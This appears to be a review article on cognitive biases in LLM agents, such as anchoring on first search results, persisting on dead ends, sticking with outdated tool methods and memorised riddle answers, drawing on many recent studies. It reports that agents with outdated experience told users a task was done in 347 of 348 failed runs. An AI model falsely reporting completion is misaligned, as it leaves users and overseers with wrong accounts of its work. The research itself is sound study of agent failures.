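Claude Sonnet 4.5's reviews didn't lower the average score of any of the six models on either kind of task. That may be because Claude hadn't written the plans, or because it is a better planner than the models that wrote them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, since it had no outside reviewer equal in ability to those models.

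Better plans also led to somewhat better results when agents carried them out. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro criticise plans that GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 400 tasks in two simulated environments. In both environments, all three models did better with the revised plans than with their first ones. On one set of 200 tasks, GPT-4o's average reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63.

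### Feedback from real attempts

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can learn from their earlier attempts at a task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran each task in the OSWorld benchmark three times and counted how many tasks an agent solved in all three runs.

In one experiment, agents could retry a failed task up to five times. Some were told only that they had failed, while others received an explanation from a simulated user, a language model with access to the agent's actions and the benchmark's evaluation of them.

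| Tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Telling an agent only which answers failed still gives it outside information, because it then knows to leave the other answers alone. A reviewer without this information has to guess which answers are wrong, and may make a correct answer wrong. The explanation also helped by clarifying what the task required. Many of the original instructions were ambiguous, so some of these failures were misunderstandings that self-review would not reliably have uncovered.

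A second experiment started with clearer instructions and tested whether agents could improve a plan over several rounds. After several attempts at a task, a model compared the successful and failed ones and wrote a plan for the next attempts. It revised the plan after seeing how those went. The researchers told it which attempts had really succeeded.

| Tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
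|---|---|---|---|
| Before any plan from earlier attempts | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| With the first plan | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| With the revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved in both rounds and Kimi improved in the first. Claude got worse with the first plan, then recovered most of the loss. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect Claude got worse because it often solves tasks by writing code, which can change things that don't appear on the screen. The model comparing the attempts may have missed these changes and given incomplete advice. Even with information about which attempts had succeeded, it could still be wrong about why.

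### What favours correction

New outside information is the best-supported condition, because it helped three fairly recent and capable models in the retry experiment. A result that the agent can check is valuable for the same reason, and it also protects right answers from needless revision. The case for an independent reviewer is weaker. Gemma lost its bias towards an answer when the answer appeared to come from another model, which suggests that separating reviewer from author can help. But Gemma also gave too much weight to bad advice, so an independent reviewer that is often wrong could be worse than having no reviewer. The decision to review in a separate session depends partly on what the reviewer should be allowed to read.

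Most of the evidence against unaided self-review comes from models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. Newer models may be better at finding their own errors, but they also get more answers right the first time, so a review has fewer errors to fix and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Outside information also has to bear on the mistaken belief. The clinic's agent could read every failed test as a sign that the cache still needed work. If it printed the appointment's stored time next to the date on the page, the result would be much harder to blame on the cache, but the agent has to think of doing that.

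## How an early guess limits the evidence an agent finds

An agent that suspects the cache searches the code for "cache" and opens the files it finds, which probably contain something that could be improved. The agent has now learned several things about caching and nothing about time zones, so the cache theory looks better supported, and the agent bases its next search on it. The chess players stayed with the smothered mate in much the same way, because they kept looking at the squares it involved.

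In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) used full logs of what agents searched for, what came back and what they opened to find the stage at which a bad start causes harm. They generated 1,000 invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about fictional people and events. Because the worlds were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory, and the researchers knew which documents supported the right answer. Ten models explored these worlds with a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with snippets, and a tool that opened one document at a time. The researchers recorded whether each agent found the relevant documents, opened them and answered correctly.

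Researchers kept the question and the documents the same but varied the starting conditions. They swapped the order of the first search results, filled the agent's history with work on a dead end, or had the user suggest a wrong answer.

### The first result

In the experiment on order, the first page of results always contained one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. Putting the document that named the wrong person first made agents more likely to give the wrong name, by 7.6 points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The effect was clear in nine of the ten models, and Claude Fable 5 gave too many empty responses to tell. When Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt instead, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

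That contrast may also partly reflect how much evidence the agents had. They had only three tool calls, so an agent that searched once and then opened both documents had one source for each name and no calls left. Order may then have decided which name agents chose, though many declined to choose. The prompt version contained all five relevant documents, three of which supported the right answer.

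Claude Opus 5 shows most clearly how the order of documents can limit what an agent reads. When the wrong document came first, the model opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 runs, but it did in about 40% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them.

The order of evidence can affect an agent's conclusion even when the agent has no control over what it reads. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models 1,050 medical cases, one observation at a time, and let them diagnose or wait after each observation. Reordering the early observations changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Yet in runs that lasted until the evidence was sufficient, the models gave nearly the same probabilities for the possible diagnoses in either order. Part of the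 problem was that models often answered too soon. When the researchers made them wait for sufficient evidence, accuracy on the cases they had answered early rose by 30 to 48 points.

### Work on a dead end

In one of Xiao and Yu's questions, the agent had to name the organisation founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. The right trail led from the event to a delegation, then to the curator and her organisation. Another trail led through the organising committee to an unrelated company. The researchers put up to ten searches along this second trail into the agent's context, formatted as if the agent had made them, then gave it twelve calls to make itself. They counted the agent as having changed strategy if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

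To test whether length alone makes an agent less likely to change strategy, a neutral version of the history contained ten searches for irrelevant documents, with the same layout and nearly the same length as the dead-end version. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in every run with no history, in 87% of runs after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead-end history. Length accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the dead-end content for another 63.5. Two dead-end searches were enough to cause a large drop.

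Most other models were much less affected. Seven of them changed strategy in every run after neutral work and in 83% to 96% of runs after the dead end, a drop of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. MiniMax changed strategy in every run in both conditions. Fable 5 wasn't tested because its safety filter rejected the invented history. The prompt also told agents to continue from where they had left off, which may explain some of the persistence.

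Xiao and Yu also let agents start down the dead end on their own by rigging the first five searches to favour it. Qwen3-Next usually stopped before reaching an unrigged search. Only 25 of its 200 runs got that far, and it changed strategy in 24 of them. Opus 5 reached an unrigged search in all but one run and changed strategy in 85% of its runs. An agent can therefore miss the evidence by stopping too early as well as by persisting with the wrong approach.

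### Whether agents defend their own decisions

Staw explained escalation of commitment in people as self-justification. If agents also stayed on a dead end to justify themselves, they should persist more with their own work than with someone else's. Xiao and Yu tested this by giving agents a written summary of the dead-end searches, described either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant.

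No model showed a detectable difference. Several had little room to show one, since the reported margins of error imply that they changed strategy in virtually every run, whether the work was described as their own or someone else's. Qwen3-Next, which had more room, changed strategy 8 points less often when the work was described as someone else's. Self-justification predicts the opposite, but this result could be due to chance.

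Gemma treated its own answers differently from another model's, but it was deciding whether to keep an answer, while these agents were choosing what to search for next. A list of earlier searches suggests a next search regardless of who ran them.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran a version of Staw's experiment on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment. If that division had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million when the model had made the first investment and $5.18 million when it had inherited the decision. Staw's students had given the failing division more when they had made the first investment themselves. In all 500 trials as an adviser, o4-mini rejected an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division.

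Two copies of the model did escalate when they discussed the decision, in 46.2% of trials when one had the final say and in 99.2% when they were equals. The size of this effect is doubtful because the paper's averages contradict each other. One division's average share is 46% in one group and 99% in the other but 49% overall, which is impossible with groups of nearly equal size.

The model o4-mini also favoured a failing division when the prompt put it under heavy personal pressure. It played a finance executive who had championed the division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, feared for their job, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the experiment had no version without these pressures for comparison, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to favour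 the division. The model may have been playing its part rather than defending a past decision.

A coding agent working alone faces conditions closer to those in which o4-mini cut its losses. But o4-mini had accounts that clearly showed which division was failing, while a failed test doesn't show a coding agent which theory is wrong.

### A wrong suggestion

In Xiao and Yu's third experiment, the user named a wrong answer, said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. Three documents written later supported the wrong answer, and three first-hand records from the time supported the right one, so a careful reader had reason to prefer the right one.

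The table compares runs with and without the wrong suggestion. "Counter-evidence" means a document supporting the right answer. A negative number means the model did slightly better with the suggestion. Fable 5 is missing because it returned empty responses.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Fall in finding counter-evidence (points) | Fall in opening it (points) | Gave the suggested answer after opening it |
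|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

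The two GPT-5.6 models made their mistake when searching. Luna included the wrong name in 14% of its queries without the suggestion and in 79% with it. Because the search tool matched keywords, these queries mostly returned documents supporting that name, and the share of runs in which Luna found any evidence against it fell from 76% to about 21%. This mistake is easy to make because searching for a name is a reasonable way to check it.

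Qwen3-Next usually still found the counter-evidence but opened it much less often. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax found and mostly opened it, but often still gave the wrong answer. GLM-5 gave the wrong name after opening counter-evidence in 25% of such runs, compared with 1% without the suggestion.

Other research has found that agents make poor use of evidence they already have. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied scientific agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 68% of runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Agents revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of runs, though in some runs they may not have needed to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, so the figures are rough. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence behind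 the correct answers. Claude agents noticed the loss but still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit for the original answers, often by ruling out the other options or relying on memory.

A user's suggestion differs somewhat from an agent's own guess. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so trusting the user often helps. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the only clear change was a 9.5-point gain for GLM-5. But those models had little reason to believe a guess about a fictional world, while the clinic's agent had a plausible theory.

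*DeepRewind* tested more realistic guesses. A research agent using GPT-4o started from either the most or the least plausible of five competing beliefs. Later evidence contradicted 24% of the conclusions it accepted when it started from the most plausible belief, and 46% when it started from the least plausible. Some of that difference is expected, since an implausible belief is more likely to be wrong. But on one set of research tasks, the agent also found fewer of the insights in the reference answers after the implausible start (12.9% instead of 17.5%), so the bad start seems to have affected the rest of its research too.

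### Instructions to look at the other side

Xiao and Yu tested two extra instructions on six of the models, keeping the wrong suggestion in place. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opened | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
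|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Seeking contrary evidence helped Luna and Sol most, whose searches had been missing it. Reading both sides helped them less, probably because an agent can't open a source for a candidate it has never seen. GLM-5 had already been opening the contrary evidence, so its 30-point gain must come from how it used the documents.

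MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu don't establish why. It may be poor at judging between conflicting sources, since even without a wrong suggestion, it gave the wrong name in 23% of the runs in which it had opened a document supporting the right one. Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis is also risky when that hypothesis is right and the model overweights contrary evidence, as Gemma did.

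### Tests that fit the guess

Agents also limit their evidence through the tests they choose. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "add two each time" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

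In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models similar puzzles, with up to 45 tests each. They tested eleven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. All the models tried more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that broke it. The ratio of breaking to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, so the improvement didn't come from challenging its guesses more.

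Testing a case that fits a guess can be useful, because, as the psychologists Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987, it can refute a guess that is broader than the truth. Most of the hidden rules in this experiment were broad, so these tests were less useful here than they might be elsewhere. The clinic's agent ran tests of this kind when it tried its cache fixes, and their failures did count against its theory.

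Two prompts adapted from research on people improved the results of models that reasoned before answering. One had the model make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect, a more concrete version of "consider the opposite". The other had the model look for two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, and the feedback used those names instead of "yes" and "no", so a triple that failed the original rule became an example of the other. Average success across the six reasoning models rose from 42% to 55% with opposites and to 57% with two rules. Models that answered immediately gained little from opposites and did slightly worse with two rules.

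Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the opposites prompt. They gave it competition mathematics problems with up to five retries, leaving its failed attempts in the context. It solved 60% of one set, up from 33% before training, although it had trained only on number puzzles. Qwen3-32B's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

### Narrowing a search in practice

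Real bugs give an agent many more places to look. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 past failures in distributed systems, which run across many computers, and asked agents to identify the faulty code. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, identified 86% of the relevant files but only 73% of the faulty blocks of code. When the bug report had no usable crash trace, the model found 95% of the blocks if the report named the faulty function and 66% if it named no relevant code.

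One failure was in ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate. The report emphasised the "quorum", the majority of servers that must agree on a change. Agents often went straight to the quorum folder and searched only there, but the faulty file was in the folder above, so no keyword could find it. They settled on a coherent but wrong explanation. In another ZooKeeper case, agents in successful and failed runs read the same log early on. In the successful runs, they searched it for "Exception" and found the crucial error. In the failed runs, they looked at particular lines or searched for messages about elections, and found other errors.

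Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision and report that agents rarely recover from it. They counted a run as a late recovery if its final diagnosis included neither of the first two source files the agent opened. Of 124 runs, 26 met this definition, but only 9 of the 80 successful runs did. However, an agent that opens the right file first does not need to recover. If the 80 successful runs are part of the 124, the other 17 late recoveries were among the 44 unsuccessful runs, a much higher share. Many failed runs therefore moved on from their first files to other wrong ones. The ZooKeeper cases are better evidence of tunnel vision than these counts.

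An agent that changes direction also needs specific candidates to investigate. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined web-search agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. About 78% of failures began with a poor choice of direction. Agents succeeded only 25% of the time when they investigated specific candidates but seldom switched between them, and 26% of the time when they switched often but searched vaguely. The most successful runs combined specific candidates with frequent switching.

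Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a second model to spot unproductive steps in an agent's search and rewrite its reasoning and next action before it acted. With this help, an agent using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B requested 10.1 different pages per question instead of 7.7, and its BrowseComp score rose from 40.9% to 48.1%. Reading more pages may explain only part of the gain, since the second model also corrected how the agent interpreted what it had already read.

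## How past success keeps agents on outdated methods

In the search experiments, the agent's first guess was wrong. A method can also work for a while and then fail, for example because someone changes a tool the agent relies on. Luchins tested something closer to the second case, since B − A − 2C solved every problem his participants saw until he switched to a new kind.

### A copy of Luchins's design

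Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, followed Luchins's design most closely. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o sums with a missing number. Some had a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel and leave 5 + 9. Others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, needed the full calculation. If models form habits as Luchins's participants did, solving six of the longer problems should make them miss the shortcut on the next six.

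The results don't show that past success keeps models on an outdated method. Starting with the longer problems never changed the number of steps in a correct solution, and it raised accuracy on the shortcut problems in four of six comparisons. The paper concludes that models have "mental sets" because they used three steps when told to reason step by step and one step otherwise, but the instruction to write out steps explains that difference without any habit.

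The published answer key also has three wrong answers out of twelve. For 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, it gives 15 instead of 16. Two of the errors are in the six shortcut problems and one is in the six longer ones. If the researchers graded with this key, a model that solved every problem correctly would score four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the longer ones, which are the highest scores any model achieved. The study is very weak evidence either way.

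### A tool that stops working

Psychologists also study habits with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested several older language models on a text version, and all of them did much worse than people. People made fewer errors based on the old rule once they had worked out the new one, but the models made no fewer of these errors with more exposure to the new rule.

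Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the card test to office work. On each turn, a user asked the agent to find a time for a meeting and draft a message about it. The agent had three groups of five tools (A, B and C) for looking up free times. The tools had different names but did the same job, and only one group worked at a time. Tools in the other two groups returned a failure with no details.

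Group A worked for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways. A worked again in one continuation, C worked for the first time in another, and B kept working in the third, a no-shift control. After turn 65, Ye split both continuations with a shift three ways again and ran them to turn 90. Continuations of the same session share their history up to the split, so any difference between them must come from what happened afterwards or from chance.

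The target share, s, is the proportion of the agent's lookup calls in one period that go to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the shares from each period after the first:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two periods scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.125 after a third such period. A low score can therefore mean that the agent ignores the working group or that it splits its calls between that group and others. To separate these cases, Ye also counted how often the agent completed the task, which required at least one call to the working group.

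| Model | Set-shifting accuracy | Turns completed in the last period | Accuracy with a prompt to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 92% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 73% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 59% | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 88% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 kept calling several groups, which wasted calls but wasn't lock-in. As a result, it had one of the lowest accuracies but the highest completion rate. When group C first began to work, GPT-5.5 sent only a quarter of its calls to C but still completed 87% of the turns.

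DeepSeek tended to commit to one group of tools. Its accuracy was 0.82 in the control, where group B kept working, and about 0.4 when the working group changed to A or C. In one run, it settled on A at the start and ignored both later shifts. When a user wanted a meeting on Tuesday morning, DeepSeek tried two of the A tools, noted "All failed", and drafted a message proposing 1:30 in the afternoon, a time it had found in the output of a time-zone tool. It repeated this for 25 turns without trying another group.

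An agent can get stuck on a habit only if it has formed one. Just before the shift from B to C, DeepSeek was sending at least 80% of its calls to B in 12 of 16 runs, and Gemini in 10 of 16. When the two models missed C in these runs, they nearly always went back to B, as Luchins's participants went back to the long method. MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16 runs, and its problem was mostly failing to find the working group rather than failing to leave an old one.

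The prompt in the last column told agents to reuse whatever had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. Much of GPT-5.5's jump from 0.14 to 0.86 probably comes from the rule against mixing, because it had missed C entirely in only 18% of turns without the prompt. DeepSeek's gain is better evidence that the prompt broke a habit, since it went from missing C in 36% of turns to never missing it. MiMo hardly changed, and missed C slightly more often.

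The prompt also nearly gives away the best strategy for this test, where one failure is good evidence that a whole group has stopped working. Real tools, by contrast, often fail once and then work again. A clearer error message saying the tool was temporarily unavailable made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, although Ye tried this in only a few runs.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed which commands were valid partway through a task. Afterward, Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 invalid calls per task to commands that had worked before, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. A persistent memory reduced these numbers to 2.05 and 0.44, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because the memory preserved commands that were no longer valid. These counts can mislead. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls when the benchmark added further difficulties, but only because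 they gave up sooner.

### A tool that accepts the old method

The tools in Ye's test at least reported their failures. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied changes that produce no error. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for the people at a meeting was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If an agent used the wrong name, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and stored a meeting with nobody in it.

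The six models were Inkling, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Two groups of agents first completed a similar task successfully in the same conversation. One group did so on the current version, so its experience was valid, while the second used the other version, so its experience was outdated. A third group had no earlier task.

| What the agent could consult | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
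|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, field or value also listed in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete documentation, field or value listed only there | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, a number has changed its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The first row is not the clearest evidence of a fault, although its figures are the most striking. The incomplete documentation gave the range of a number without its meaning, such as a priority from 1 to 4 with no indication of which end was highest. The user had explained the meaning during the earlier task. Agents without experience had to guess, and often guessed right. Agents with outdated experience followed the user's explanation, which was sensible when nothing suggested a change. If they made a mistake, it was not checking the result afterwards.

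The failures in the second row are harder to excuse because the tool's definition, which the agent receives with every request, listed "guests", and agents still wrote "attendees". New agents with the same definition almost always succeeded.

Agents almost never noticed these failures. In 347 of the 348 failed runs where the agent had complete documentation and outdated experience, it told the user in its final message that the task was done.

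### Why the agents stopped checking

Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run when nothing else listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched it in at most 6% of runs. Before acting, they often referred to the earlier task instead. In one run, GLM wrote that it could search again, "but I already know the format from the previous search". In another, it noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

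The earlier call alone seems to be enough to make agents use the old field. In most of the earlier calendar tasks where the tool definition listed the fields, the agent hadn't looked anything up, so the conversation contained no old documentation. Agents still used the old field in 61% of the runs that followed. They also copied details that didn't matter. When only the documentation described the fields, every experienced agent wrote the start time in the same format as before, while 77% of new agents chose that format.

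Agents did worse the more often an outdated method had worked for them. In a comparison using complete documentation, agents succeeded 46% of the time after one outdated task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. Agents with valid experience succeeded at least 97% of the time.

This looks like what Wan and colleagues call conversational inertia, in which agents imitate their earlier replies, but copying from the conversation can't be the whole cause. Xu and colleagues also tested agents that started a new session with only a memory file they had written for themselves. The final task depended on information from the earlier one, such as who was on a review panel, so the agents needed their notes. Outdated experience lowered success by 27 percentage points compared with valid experience, while the drop was 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation. Agents had often written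 the old field or value into their notes. Those with only notes searched the documentation in 24% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation, which may explain part of the smaller loss.

### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to make agents with outdated experience notice the change. This table gives the results with complete documentation. A model call is one run of the model within the agent loop.

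| Remedy | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| New version number and a notice of the update | 50% | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's final request | 99% | 3.7 |
| The service returns what it has stored | 79% | 4.6 |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

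Few agents acted on the notice of the update. The standing instruction in the system prompt made things worse. Agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task and 4% in the final task. Looking up the old version probably gave them more reason to think they already knew the answer.

Putting the same instruction in the final request made every agent read the documentation, and nearly all of them then succeeded. But this improvement depends on the documentation containing the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent still read it, and the success rate rose only from 23% to 25%.

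Checking the result raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. It didn't stop agents from trying the old method first, but the stored result showed that the method had failed, regardless of what the agent believed about the tool. An agent that reads back a meeting with no participants can't easily go on thinking that it invited them. Agents that checked without being told to usually recovered as well. With the tool definition listing the current fields or with a changed number, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old method and then read back the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that didn't read it back failed.

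Agents that checked used 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, while agents with valid experience used 2.9 and 3.1. Some of the checking agents' calls went to repairing the mistake, so checking should take fewer calls when nothing has changed. Having the service return the stored object takes fewer calls, but agents can overlook it. In 59 of the 77 failures that remained under this remedy, the agent received a plainly wrong object and did nothing about it.

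Copying can also help, because agents can evidently pick up careful checking from an earlier task along with its mistake. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with one they wrote, ending with a check of the stored result, 84% of agents checked their own result too, and 88% succeeded despite the outdated method. Without the check in the example, 58% succeeded.

All six models ran in a very simple loop, and several are small, fast versions. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every result without being asked and succeeded every time with complete documentation, so not all models have this problem. A harness that runs its own checks might prevent much of it.

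### Habits from training

A model also has habits from training, because its training data contained some problems and solutions many times. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* by removing the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days.

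Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of the original riddles and 51% of the altered versions. A hundred people solved 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered versions. Models that could recite more of the riddles did better on the originals, but the more a model had memorised a particular riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version. All the models answered without their extended reasoning modes, which might have helped them notice the change.

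*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diagnosis, with 5,383 pairs of cases. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden chest pain and trouble breathing. In the control version, he has previously had a collapsed lung, and the diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung. Everything else stays the same, including a relative who had a collapsed lung. A model falls into the trap if it diagnoses a collapsed lung in both versions.

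The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, counts only pairs in which the model got the control right:

Bias Trap Rate = traps given the control's diagnosis / controls diagnosed correctly

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed the most controls correctly but had trap rates of 52% and 61%, higher than those of many weaker models. Chen and colleagues call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness" and conclude that stronger models can be more susceptible because they learn common patterns so well that they overlook contrary evidence.

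Their measure doesn't support that conclusion well, because a model can avoid the trap by giving some third, equally wrong diagnosis. The paper also reports how many pairs each model got entirely right, which makes it possible to work out what happened in the rest:

| Model | Controls correct | Trap: same diagnosis again | Trap: correct | Trap: some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
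| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 7% | 44% | 18% | 38% |

The three right-hand columns cover only the pairs whose control the model got right. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate in the table, but it made other mistakes more often and was less likely than GPT-5 to diagnose the trap correctly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well on this comparison despite their different trap rates. Gemini's results fit the claim better. But the paper reports no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness, and GPT-5 got both cases right in more pairs than any other model working without an added agent procedure.

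There is also some doubt about the reference answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided by vote which trap cases pointed clearly enough to the new diagnosis, and were then among the models tested. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96%, which makes serious errors less likely. But the researchers deliberately chose cases with two almost equally probable diagnoses, so changing one detail may not always make the new diagnosis clearly correct.

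The benchmark is stronger evidence that models miss decisive details. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the detail that should have changed the diagnosis. In others, it mentioned the detail but didn't follow it up, or invented a reason why it fitted the first diagnosis. Qwen3-32B initially got 12% of pairs entirely right. It got 20% right when the researchers had it list the patient's symptoms separately from its first impression, look up evidence that distinguished the candidate diseases, and check whether any expected signs were missing.

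In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 medical questions in which a familiar answer was wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best models of late 2024 scored about 50%. Larger models generally did better within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, which counts against the claim about stronger models.

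Researchers first applied the idea of the Einstellung effect to a much earlier generation of models. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, who look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street and Chelsea in a group of gay neighbourhoods. Contestants solved 285 of 494 puzzles, while GPT-4 solved at most 7.

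When the researchers mixed groups from different puzzles, which left fewer misleading links, GPT-4 solved up to 68. With new groups made of synonyms, it solved up to 471. The misleading clues probably mattered, but sorting synonyms is also far easier than recognising British trivia, so the experiment can't show how much the clues mattered. The models also had no series of practice problems, so the experiment is more like those that planted a misleading clue than like Luchins's.

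### How closely agents resemble people

The more people and agents practice a method, the harder it is for them to abandon it. Crooks and McNeil found this in people solving water jar problems, and Xu and colleagues found it in agents using software tools. People and agents can also be confident that they have nothing left to check. One of the chess players insisted that the shorter checkmate was impossible, and agents wrote that they already knew the format.

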